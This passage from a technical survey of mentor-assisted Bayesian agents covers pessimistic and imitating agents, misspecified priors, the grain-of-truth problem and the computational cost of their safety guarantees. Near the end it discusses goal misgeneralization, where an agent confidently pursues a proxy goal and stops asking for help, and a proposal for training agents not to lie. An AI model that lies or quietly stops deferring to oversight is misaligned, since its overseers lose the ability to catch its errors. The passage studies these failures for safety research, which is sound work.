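| Kosoy's agent: low regret, few queries | the true world paired with the true mentor, in a finite list of pairs that are all ε-sane |
| Mentee: θ_t tends to 0, mentor-level reward | the true environment and the true mentor policy |
| Pessimistic agent: θ_t tends to 0, mentor-level reward | the true environment and the true mentor policy |
| Pessimistic agent: probably never the first to cause event E | the true environment, and a version of it that gives no reward after E |
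| Imitating agent: all results | the true mentor policy |

The proofs for the pessimistic and imitating agents use the gambler argument to show that the weight of the truth does not tend to 0. The argument does not apply to a false hypothesis, whose weight can fall arbitrarily close to 0.

The pessimistic agent can lose one of its two kinds of guarantee and keep the other. The proof of Theorem 11 does not use the mentor-models, so an agent that models its mentor wrongly may ask too rarely or too often but is still protected against unprecedented events. If the prior contains the truth but no version of it in which a flood is followed by zero reward, the agent can match its mentor and stop asking, but it has no protection against being the first to cause a flood.

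Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many contexts, since a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly.

### A bridge that holds until it rains

Suppose an agent must decide each day whether to cross a bridge. It cares only about the next reward, which is 1 if it crosses and the bridge holds, 0 if it crosses and the bridge collapses, and 0.6 if it stays home. It gives equal prior weight to two world-models, one in which the bridge holds 99 percent of the time and one in which it holds 50 percent. In fact, the bridge always holds when dry and collapses when wet. The mentor knows this and crosses only on dry days.

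Each dry crossing multiplies the odds of the 99 percent model by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. After 100 dry crossings, the odds in its favour are 1.98¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁹ to 1.

The pessimistic agent with β = 0.99 stops asking long before that. At first it considers both models, so crossing has a worst case of 0.5 and the agent prefers to stay home. On dry days it queries with a probability of about 0.1, because the mentor would cross and might earn 0.99. After seven dry crossings, the 99 percent model has more than 0.99 of the weight, so the agent crosses by itself and its query probability is 0.

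When it then rains, the agent does not ask for help, even if it knows that its mentor stays at home in the rain. It values the mentor's choice at 0.6 and crossing at 0.99, so it judges the mentor too cautious. It crosses, and the bridge collapses. More pessimism would hardly have helped. After 100 dry crossings, the agent would consider the 50 percent model only if β were within about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ of 1, and that model doesn't account for rain either.

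A check on how well the surviving model fits the data would not have revealed a problem, because the 99 percent model gives 100 successful crossings in a row a probability of 0.37.

Other agents may do better here, depending on whether their hypotheses distinguish wet days from dry ones. Suppose the imitating agent has two equally weighted mentor-models, "crosses every day" and "crosses only when dry". The models agree on all 100 dry days, so the agent never asks on those days. On the first wet day they disagree completely, so it asks with probability 1. Mentee, with the same two mentor-models, expects an information gain of ln 2 from seeing what the mentor does in the rain. With η = 1, it asks with probability at least 0.35, and if it doesn't ask, it crosses. Plaut's agent would ask if its measure of distance put wet days far from dry ones.

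Both the pessimistic agent and the imitator had stopped asking for help by the hundredth day, but only one of them would soon ask again. A falling query rate shows that the hypotheses an agent still takes seriously give it no reason to ask for help in the situations it has been meeting, but it is not evidence that any of those hypotheses is right.

### Where the posterior goes instead

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses *misspecified* if it leaves out the truth. Collecting more data does not add the missing hypothesis. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, notes that in models with finitely many parameters a missing truth is a somewhat bigger problem than a badly chosen prior, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

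More data push the posterior towards the least bad of the available hypotheses. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) gives conditions under which the weight gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, meaning those that give the data the highest probability in the long run. In the bridge example, suppose that somebody rebuilds the bridge after every collapse, the agent survives, and it rains on one day in ten. If the agent crosses daily, the odds of the 99 percent model still grow by a factor of about 1.25 per crossing on average, and they would grow for any share of wet days below about 15 percent. The agent becomes certain that the failure rate is 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, so it has no reason to ask. Its queries fall to zero, as Corollary 7 guarantees, but it averages a reward of 0.90 per day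 when its mentor would average 0.96, so the guarantee of mentor-level reward fails.

The measure of fit also does not depend on what matters to the agent. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) points out that when a model is misspecified, the best-fitting hypothesis determines the limiting estimate, whatever quantity one wanted to estimate. A hypothesis can therefore fit best by predicting unimportant details well, even if the one thing it gets wrong is a catastrophic outcome.

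Sometimes there is no single best hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers two hypotheses about a coin, that heads has probability 0.2 or 0.8. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. But each toss changes the odds between them by a factor of four, so chance alone produces a strong belief in one or the other. After 100 tosses, the odds favor one hypothesis by at least 256 to 1 with probability about 0.76.

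If the coin is now the mentor, and the imitating agent has these two hypotheses and α = 0.01, the agent queries with probability 0.6 while both hypotheses are top models. Once the mentor's answers include four more heads than tails, or four more tails than heads, one hypothesis drops out of the top models. This takes 16 queries on average. The agent then never asks again, and since it learns only from queries, it never discovers its mistake. From then on, it chooses heads either 80 percent or 20 percent of the time, depending on which hypothesis is left.

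Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that an imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the hypothesis in its set that best approximates the mentor would rarely cause one. The coin example shows why that condition matters. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 0.001 under the mentor, but 0.107 under the hypothesis the agent may have settled on.

With infinitely many hypotheses, the posterior may never settle. The same 2014 paper reports a classification example by Grünwald and Langford in which most of the weight stays on bad models forever, but the favored one keeps changing. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* notes that people use Bayesian inference in this situation all the time, although it was never designed for it. An agent with such a posterior might ask for help in bursts indefinitely, so a prior that omits the truth can also prevent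 queries from vanishing.

Part of the Bayesian guarantee survives even if no hypothesis is true, as Demski and Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2019). If we score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, a Bayesian's total score never falls more than ln(1/w) behind that of a hypothesis with prior weight w. On the bridge, the agent's lifetime score is therefore at most 0.69 below that of the 99 percent model. This doesn't help on a wet day, when the 99 percent model is itself wrong. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that the known optimality results for *actions*, as opposed to predictions, all require realizability.

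### Mentors who change

The pessimistic and imitating agents can include a mentor who gets tired among their mentor-models. If the prior contains the mentor's real policy, the theorems still hold, but their guarantees are weaker. For example, an imitator with a perfect model of such a mentor also reproduces the mistakes the mentor makes when tired.

A mentor who changes late is harder for a prior to account for. Suppose the prior gives weight 1/2 to a mentor-model that always goes left and, for each n, weight 1/(2n(n + 1)) to a model that goes left until step n and right from then on. With α = 0.01, the imitating agent queries at each of the first nine steps, sees the mentor go left each time, and never asks again, so it doesn't notice if the mentor changes at step one million.

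The prior contains the truth in this case, with a weight of about 5 × 10⁻¹³, but α is too large, because Theorem 2 requires it to be smaller than that weight. If the designer lowers α enough, the agent queries at each of the first million steps, sees the change, and then stops querying. The agent can guard against a change at step n only if it is still querying at step n.

Whether an unnoticed change in the mentor does harm depends on why the mentor changed. An agent that stopped asking before its mentor grew tired is better off for missing the change, but if the mentor changed because a road closed, the agent needed to know.

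### Mentors who reason about the agent

A mentor may also form expectations about the agent and act on them. For example, a driving instructor who thinks the pupil has become complacent may deliberately do something unexpected. In such cases, the agent's prior may be *unable* to contain the truth.

Suppose a mentor with two possible actions always works out which one the agent considers more likely and takes the other. If the agent asks n times in a row, its beliefs give the mentor's n answers a joint probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But if the mentor's policy had prior weight w, the agent's beliefs would give those answers a probability of at least w. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the two bounds conflict after 101 queries. Any positive w leads to a conflict after enough queries, so this mentor's policy has zero weight in the agent's prior, whatever that prior is.

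It follows that no set of mentor-models can contain every policy able to compute the agent's beliefs about those models. For example, if the agent considers all policies that a program can run in linear time, then calculating the agent's beliefs must take more than linear time. Otherwise the contrary mentor would be a linear-time policy and belong to the set.

Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. They asked for a reasonably large class of strategies in which each player gives the others' strategies positive weight, and the best response to such beliefs is also in the class. Small classes like this exist, such as the strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperate until some chosen step and defect forever after anybody defects. For large classes, researchers long had mostly impossibility results.

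*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives a general solution, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats it at greater length. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends the solution. All the players have access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program itself uses the device. A program could use the oracle to find which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then give the other. The oracle avoids this contradiction by choosing between the two answers with equal probability, which makes the program's output random too.

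The strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle include all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who choose by posterior sampling eventually play almost the best response to one another, even in a computable game whose rules they don't know. Their theorems concern players who maximise reward and have no mentor, so applying them to the pessimistic or imitating agent would take a further proof. The strategies are also only *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely but can never tell how close it is.

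Even if the prior contains the mentor's policy, a mentor who reasons about the agent may also violate the fairness condition in the imitating agent's result about unlikely events. For example, the mentor may become more careful whenever the agent has made the recent choices.

### Environments that contain the agent

The environment raises the same problem, because the agent's computer is part of it. If the temperature of a server room depends on what the agent is calculating, an exact world-model would have to reproduce those calculations, which include running the world-model itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent modelling its environment in every detail would need a model of itself as big as itself, which wouldn't fit inside the agent.

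They add that an agent might have the right laws of physics and the right starting conditions among its hypotheses but be unable to work out what follows from them. Bayes' rule is then of little use, because reweighting a hypothesis requires the definite probability it gives each observation. For the present theorems, a true hypothesis that the agent cannot evaluate is effectively missing.

### Would a larger set of hypotheses help?

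The usual reply, which Cohen and Hutter also give, is to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express. That set includes "the bridge collapses when wet". The next section discusses how much computation so many hypotheses require. Even an agent with unlimited computing power would have two problems besides the contrary mentor.

A model can be in the prior and still have too little weight to affect what the agent does. Like the earlier pair of models that differ only about a red button, "always holds" and "collapses when wet" make the same predictions on dry days, so their relative weights don't change. If mentioning rain takes 20 extra bits and each bit halves the prior weight, the wet-collapse model has about one millionth of the other's weight until the first wet crossing. The pessimistic agent ignores it at β = 0.99, and would need a β within about one millionth of 1 to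 take it into account.

A prior over all computable environments can also make an agent behave badly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows this for AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward under such a prior. For any computable policy, however foolish, the prior can include a world-model that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. If this model has enough weight, AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects more than a small reward ε from doing so. Nothing it observes while following the policy is evidence against the predicted loss of reward, because that prediction applies only after a departure. The paper calls this a *dogmatic prior*, and also shows that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is optimal under some universal prior.

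The threatening model has the same form as the zero-reward model that protects the pessimistic agent from unprecedented events, so a model that keeps an agent away from disaster can also keep it stuck in a poor policy.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), extra exploration such as posterior sampling can alleviate the problem. Such exploration is dangerous in a world with traps, but a mentor can do it for the agent. Suppose the agent has two world-models, a threatening one with weight 0.99 and the true one, in which departing from the foolish policy is harmless, with weight 0.01. The foolish policy earns 0.3 per step and the mentor's policy earns 0.9, and the agent knows how the mentor would act. Mentee expects to gain about 0.056 from watching, so with η = 1 it queries on roughly 3 percent of steps. The pessimistic agent draws the true model once in a hundred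 steps and then queries with probability 0.3, so it queries about once in 330 steps. For either agent, the first query refutes the threat if the mentor departs from the foolish policy, because the reward stays positive. If the mentor happens to follow the foolish policy too, the threat remains unrefuted.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, requires less of the prior. A hypothesis can describe part of the world without assigning probabilities to the rest, and the agent plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows.

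Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the machinery for a finite number of outcomes. A hypothesis is a set of evaluators. Each consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and assigns to a plan with return f the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b.

The plan's value under the hypothesis is the lowest value that any evaluator in the set gives it. The agent averages over several hypotheses as a Bayesian would if it has sensible weights for them, and takes the minimum if it has no grounds for weights. The offset, b, is used for learning. When an observation rules out some histories, ordinary updating discards them, while the infra-Bayesian update takes the value they would have contributed and adds it to b. This keeps the agent's later choices consistent with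 its original plan.

In the bridge example, a suitable hypothesis would be "on dry days the bridge holds with a probability of at least 0.99; on wet days, anything may happen". This is true, though it makes no definite prediction for wet days. The worst-case probability that the bridge holds is 0.99 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so the agent crosses only when it is dry. It remains cautious on wet days however many dry crossings it makes, whereas the pessimistic agent's caution lasted for seven dry crossings.

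The designer still had to think of including the weather. The hypothesis "It holds with a probability of at least 0.95 on any day" also leaves some things unspecified, but it is false, and an agent that relies on it will cross in the rain. "Anything may happen on any day" is true, but an agent that relies on it will stay at home forever. Realizability now requires only that some hypothesis be true in what it specifies, and the designer has to find one that is also informative enough to act on.

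The experiments so far are small. Aryal and colleagues tested problems without states, where no action has lasting effects, and found that their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. It also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of a box depend on an earlier prediction of the agent's choice. That result is relevant to mentors who predict what the agent will do, but the experiments included no mentor. Kosoy's *Imprecise multi-armed bandits* (2025), which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites, represents the uncertainty that no learning can remove as a game against an opponent. Bandit problems have no traps, so failing to ask for help in them cannot do lasting harm.

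### Queries that never stop

A designer who doubts the prior could also force the agent to keep asking by never letting θ_t fall below some minimum p. The query rate would then no longer fall to zero. With p = 0.01, the mentor answers at least 10,000 queries on average in a million steps.

In return, the agent notices a change in its mentor after about 100 steps. If the minimum query probability fell slowly instead, the query rate would still fall to zero, but the agent would take longer to detect a change. With a minimum of 1/t, the chance of no forced query between step n and a later step m is n/m, so if the mentor changes at step one million, the agent has only an even chance of asking again before step two million. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent starts its scheduled periods under a mentor at a rate of t^(−1/3). With that rate as the minimum, the wait after a change at step one million is again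 about 100 steps.

Forced queries work poorly against a danger that gives no warning. The bridge-crossing agent survives the first wet day only if a forced query falls on that day, which has probability p. The query teaches the agent nothing, because the mentor stays at home, nobody tests the bridge, and neither of the agent's world-models connects the mentor's choice with the rain. The risk is the same on the next wet day, so even an agent that asks on half of all days has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving ten wet days.

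## What the guarantees cost in computation

A designer can add hypotheses to make the prior more likely to contain the truth, but the agent then has to run all of them. Some agents must also plan far ahead at every step.

| Agent | What it must weigh | What it must plan or search for |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's agent | N listed pairs of a world and a mentor | nothing, once it has a policy for each pair |
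| Mentee | every computable environment and a set of mentor policies | the best policy on average; the expected information gain from lessons of every length |
| Pessimistic agent | world-models and mentor-models | the plan with the best worst case; the value of a sampled mentor-model in a sampled world |
| Imitating agent | mentor-models | nothing; it needs only the top models' probabilities for the next action |
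| Plaut and colleagues' agent | a finite list of policies | the nearest stored input |

### Hypotheses that no program can weigh

Cohen and Hutter's main example of a large enough set is the set of all *semicomputable* world-models. For each of these models, a program can produce estimates that rise towards the true probability, but it may never determine how far below the true value they are.

Suppose a model with a prior weight of 0.2 searches for an odd perfect number before it predicts anything. Nobody knows whether one exists. If the search succeeds, the model may then predict the history perfectly. If the search never ends, the model assigns the history zero probability. While the search runs, the agent cannot compute any model's share of the posterior. A faster computer would not solve the problem, because no general procedure can determine which programs will finish.

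Mentee's environments are easier to compute, because for each one a program can calculate every probability to any desired accuracy. But no program can list all of these environments and nothing else. If one could, a second program could go down the list and, at step n, produce whichever of two rewards is less likely under the nth environment. The second program would then be a computable environment missing from the list. Cohen and colleagues give an algorithm that computes Mentee's quantities to a chosen precision, but a machine can only run it on a smaller set of environments than the one in the theorem.

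Even with a short list, Mentee has to account for a great many possible futures. It can ignore lessons longer than 99 steps if an error of up to 0.01 in θ_t is acceptable. But with two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible outcomes, so a 99-step lesson has about 10⁸⁹ possible histories.

### Programs with a time limit

The time and memory limits in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem restrict the world-models to a set that a machine can handle in principle. A designer can list these models by adding a clock to each program. If a program exceeds its limits, the clock stops it and substitutes a default output.

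The first obstacle is the number of programs. There are about 2¹⁰¹, or 2.5 × 10³⁰, programs of up to 100 bits, which is about the length of twelve characters of text. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ programs per second would need about 80,000 years to check them all once, and planning would take additional time.

Each check may also be slow. The programs in this set use random bits to produce samples, but Bayes' rule requires the probability that each program assigned to what happened. The direct way to find that probability is to run the program on every possible string of random bits. If the program has used 50 random bits so far, that takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, runs.

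In an appendix, Cohen and Hutter present an algorithm that approximates the pessimistic agent. It takes the probabilities as given and begins by finding the top models. Since the list of models is infinite, the algorithm can't check them all, so it bounds how much the unchecked ones could matter.

1. It takes the next model from a list sorted by prior weight and multiplies that weight by the probability the model gave to the whole history. Call the result the model's score.
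2. It subtracts the model's prior weight from a running total of unchecked weight.
3. It sorts the checked models by score and ignores any that score below the prior weight of the next unchecked model, which might overtake them.
4. It adds up the remaining scores from the top. If some group of models has more than β of all the scores plus all the unchecked weight, that group holds more than β of the posterior, even if every unchecked model turns out to fit perfectly.
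5. It confirms that the group would not exceed β without its last member, even if the unchecked models turn out to count for nothing. If so, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

Suppose the prior weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and β is 0.9. The first model gives the history a probability of 0.001, the second gives it 0.2, and all the others give it 0. The second model holds 99 percent of the posterior, but after checking four models the algorithm can guarantee only that it holds at least 44 percent. The algorithm has to check eight models before it can guarantee more than 90 percent.

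The same caution is impractical for a list of programs. Suppose each program of L bits has a prior weight of 4⁻ᴸ, so that the weights add up to 1 and all the programs longer than L bits have a combined weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Suppose also that the true program has 100 bits and predicts everything perfectly, and that every other program fails immediately. The true program's score is then 4⁻¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻²⁰⁰. For β = 0.99, the unchecked weight must fall to about a hundredth of that score, so the algorithm checks more than 2²⁰⁷ programs, although the true program is among the first 2¹⁰¹.

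If the observations are random, the computation needed grows with time. Each fair coin toss halves the true model's score, so the unchecked weight has to halve too, and the number of programs to check roughly doubles. After 1,000 tosses, that number has grown by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. The imitating agent has the same difficulty with a mentor who acts at random, although only the steps on which it queries add to the computation.

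### Finding the worst case

The second half of the algorithm plans k steps ahead, where k is the smallest number for which γᵏ is at most a chosen error ε. It lists every possible history of that length and works backwards. At each point, it finds the lowest expected value that any top model gives each action, then picks the action for which this value is highest.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent looks k = 459 steps ahead, and eight outcomes per step give about 3 × 10⁴¹⁴ histories. An agent that gives little weight to the distant future, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, looks only 22 steps ahead but still has about 7 × 10¹⁹ histories to consider.

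The algorithm samples the world-model and mentor-model for the query decision with the same search it uses to find the top models. For each, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and runs the search with that number in place of β. The last model the search adds is the sample. This works because the models' weights, laid end to end, cover the interval from 0 to 1, so the random number falls in each model's stretch with probability equal to its weight.

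The algorithm's planning step differs from the agent's definition only in that it picks the worst world-model anew at every step, rather than one worst model for the entire plan. Suppose there are two top models, and a bold plan has expected rewards of 0.9 then 0.1 under one and 0.1 then 0.9 under the other. Ignoring discounting, the plan is worth 1 under both. A safe plan has an expected reward of 0.4 at each step, or 0.8 in total. The agent as defined chooses the bold plan. The algorithm combines the bad first step of one model with the bad second step of the other, so it values the bold plan at 0.2 and chooses the safe one.

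In this example, the algorithm's choice falls well short of the best plan as Cohen and Hutter define it, although they present the algorithm as an ε-optimal approximation. The safety theorem still seems to hold. As long as the model with zero reward after event E is a top model, any action that causes E has a worst case of 0, and the algorithm queries if it finds nothing better. The results that the agent matches its mentor and stops asking would need new proofs, because the existing ones concern the single worst model.

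### A list short enough to run

Planning takes far less computation in a finite Markov decision process, because the planner needs one value per state instead of one per history. With 100 states, two actions and ten top models, planning 459 steps ahead and choosing the worst case anew at every step takes about 92 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

Researchers have long known how to plan for the worst case within a margin of error around known transition probabilities. Cohen and Hutter object that such a margin has to hold in every state, and the agent would have to visit all the failure states it is supposed to avoid in order to establish it.

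Kosoy's agent avoids these visits because it starts with a list of N hypotheses and can work out a long-run optimal policy for each one in advance. Checking a planned action against the remaining hypotheses then takes at most N lookups. If the agent has just discarded the hypothesis it was following, it may have to check every action. With 1,024 hypotheses and ten actions, that is about 10,000 lookups.

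The list stays short only if the designer already knows a lot. With ten states and two actions, there are 10²⁰ possible transition rules even if nothing happens at random. A designer who lists a thousand of them has ruled out nearly all of the possibilities without evidence. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) observes that nobody can generally anticipate every situation an autonomous system will meet.

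### Why more hypotheses also weaken the guarantees

A longer list also leaves less prior weight for each hypothesis. The table compares lists of a thousand and a million equally weighted hypotheses. It assumes a 1 percent risk of failure for the pessimistic and imitating agents, and two actions for the imitating agent.

| | 1,000 hypotheses | 1,000,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight of the truth | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
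| Models to update at each step | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pessimistic agent: largest 1 − β | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Imitating agent: steps before its bound on queries says anything | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Kosoy's agent: horizon needed for the same regret bound | (baseline) | 2 × 10¹⁸ times longer |

The computing time per step grows a thousandfold, but the bounds for the imitating agent and Kosoy's agent worsen by factors of a trillion or more.

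Unequal prior weights can limit how much a longer list of hypotheses weakens the guarantees. A designer who expands the list from a thousand hypotheses to a million could leave 99 percent of the weight on the original thousand and divide the rest among the additions. If the truth is in the original list, the guarantees hardly change, but the longer list wasn't needed. If the truth is one of the additions, its weight is about 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻⁶ under equal weights, so the guarantees are weaker.

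### What an approximation has to get right

The agent doesn't need to compute the posterior exactly, because the proof of Theorem 11 allows bounded error. Suppose the approximate weight of the zero-reward model μ_E is always at least a tenth of its exact weight. The agent then leaves μ_E out of its top models only if the exact weight falls to 10(1 − β), so the bound on the risk is ten times larger. The designer can compensate by making 1 − β ten times smaller.

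No fixed β protects the agent forever if approximation errors accumulate. For example, if each update loses 0.1 percent of μ_E's weight, the approximate weight after 10,000 steps is about 22,000 times too small. The same problem applies to the imitating agent's weight on the true mentor-model.

Sampling from the posterior has a different weakness, which is that it can miss models with very little weight. Even in the mildest case considered earlier, 1 − β had to be 4.8 × 10⁻⁹. A thousand random samples would almost certainly miss a model with that weight, and the agent would need about 960 million to have a 99 percent chance of drawing it at least once. An ensemble of ten neural networks that vote is much coarser than a thousand samples.

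The approximation must also be able to represent the zero-reward models, and its estimate of the worst case must not be too high. If a quick search fails to find a bad outcome, the agent may go ahead with a fatal plan. An estimate that is too low leads to extra queries but does not by itself make the agent act dangerously.

### Small tables and low quantiles

Extreme pessimism is easy to program for a small world, but it can make an agent useless. Cohen and Hutter describe Heger's 1994 method, Q̂-learning, which maximises the worst possible return in a known Markov decision process. In 2003, Gaskett found experimentally that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good. Q̂-learning has no counterpart to β, which lets the pessimistic agent ignore unlikely models.

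Bernardi, Reber, Wache, Barnett and Clarke, with Cohen as their research mentor, came nearest to testing the pessimistic agent. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* summarises their work. Their agent replaces world-models with a distribution over each action's *Q-value*, the future reward it can expect after taking that action in the current state, and judges the action by a low quantile of that distribution. For example, suppose the Q-value of a familiar action is certainly 0.5 and that of an untried one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The 5 percent quantiles are 0.5 and 0.05, so the agent prefers the familiar action, although both have the same average.

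The team tested the method on a grid with random rewards and movements. Cliffs surrounded the grid, and an agent that stepped over the edge received a reward of 0 forever. The mentor moved at random but never stepped off. The agent learned to collect more reward than its mentor, stopped asking for help and never fell. The summary doesn't include query rates or the number of runs, so the result can't be compared with Mentee's 6.7 percent on its own grid.

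No theorem covers this agent. A low quantile resembles a worst case over the most credible models, but the agent has no model in which a particular unprecedented event ends all reward. It is cautious about an action because it has little data on it. On a small grid, stepping over the edge is a distinct action in a distinct state, so the agent can learn about it separately. With camera images as input, the agent would have to generalise between states and might extend its confidence about safe ground to the edge. The team planned to use networks to estimate the quantiles in a pole-balancing task, where dropping the pole would count as the disaster.

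### Agents that learn a single goal

Larger agents usually rely on neural networks, and a network may learn only one of several goals that fit its training data. Another team at the same camp gave an example with CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the team moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end.

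*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, including Plaut, 2024) studies whether asking a supervisor for help can protect agents against this kind of failure.

The Bayesian agents may help explain why such requests are hard to time. Like the two mentor-models in the bridge example, the goals "collect the coin" and "reach the end" lead to the same actions in every training level. An imitating agent that still considered both would ask for help as soon as the coin was somewhere else. A network that has learned only "reach the end" may be entirely confident then, because it no longer represents the alternative. If so, a rule that makes it ask when it is uncertain would fail to trigger a request when it needs help, and the low query rate would be mistaken for success.

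### An adversary in place of the minimum

Cohen calls the pessimistic agent "definitely not tractable" in a forum post and suggests replacing the minimum over models with an adversary. The adversary would search for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the agent's plan turns out badly.

*Safety cases for pessimism* turns this into a training procedure. An adversary is trained to produce a world-model in which the agent's rewards are low, but the model must fit the recorded observations and rewards nearly as well as the best available one. The agent then trains inside this world-model. The permitted gap in fit plays the role of β, since a larger gap lets the adversary use less plausible models.

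The post argues that this would discourage lying. If every lie in the training data was punished, the adversary can choose a world in which all lies are punished, including those too subtle for people to notice. The agent can try new lies there without causing harm.

The argument depends on how well the adversary searches. A weak adversary may not find the world in which a subtle lie is punished, and the agent would then overestimate the value of lying. The allowance is also hard to set. If the loss measures both fit and simplicity on a logarithmic scale, then β = 1 − 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a total allowance of about 19 units, or an average of 0.00002 per step over a million steps. If training can't measure losses that finely, the designer must either allow far more implausible worlds or risk excluding the one that matters.

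Too much pessimism could leave the agent with no action it considers acceptable. The post proposes applying pessimism only to selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and otherwise maximising expected reward. This would reduce false alarms but, like leaving out the doomsday models, it requires the designer to know in advance which questions matter. The post reports no experiments and proves nothing about the trained version.

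### Would better inference be enough?

Cohen and Hutter expect their agent to benefit from progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning. Cohen is less hopeful about approximations in the forum post, where he expects the most powerful versions of the agent to use state-of-the-art AI instead of proper Bayesian reasoning and planning.

Cohen worked on one part of the problem in his thesis, where he writes that both the pessimistic and the imitating agent need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty. He presents a new method for *Gaussian processes*, which predict an unknown function and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Computing time normally grows as n³, where n is the number of data points. With the new method it grows as n log n, and memory grows as n instead of n². For a million data points, this means about 2 × 10⁷ operations instead of 10¹⁸, ignoring constants. Cohen reports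 that the method also predicts much better than the usual fast methods on standard regression tests.

This makes careful uncertainty estimates practical for much larger data sets, but the theorems still don't apply directly. A Gaussian process spreads its belief over a continuum of functions and normally gives each one a probability of zero, whereas the gambler argument needs the true function to have positive weight. Planning also takes its own computation. Even an agent given the exact posterior would have 3 × 10⁴¹⁴ histories to search in the example above.
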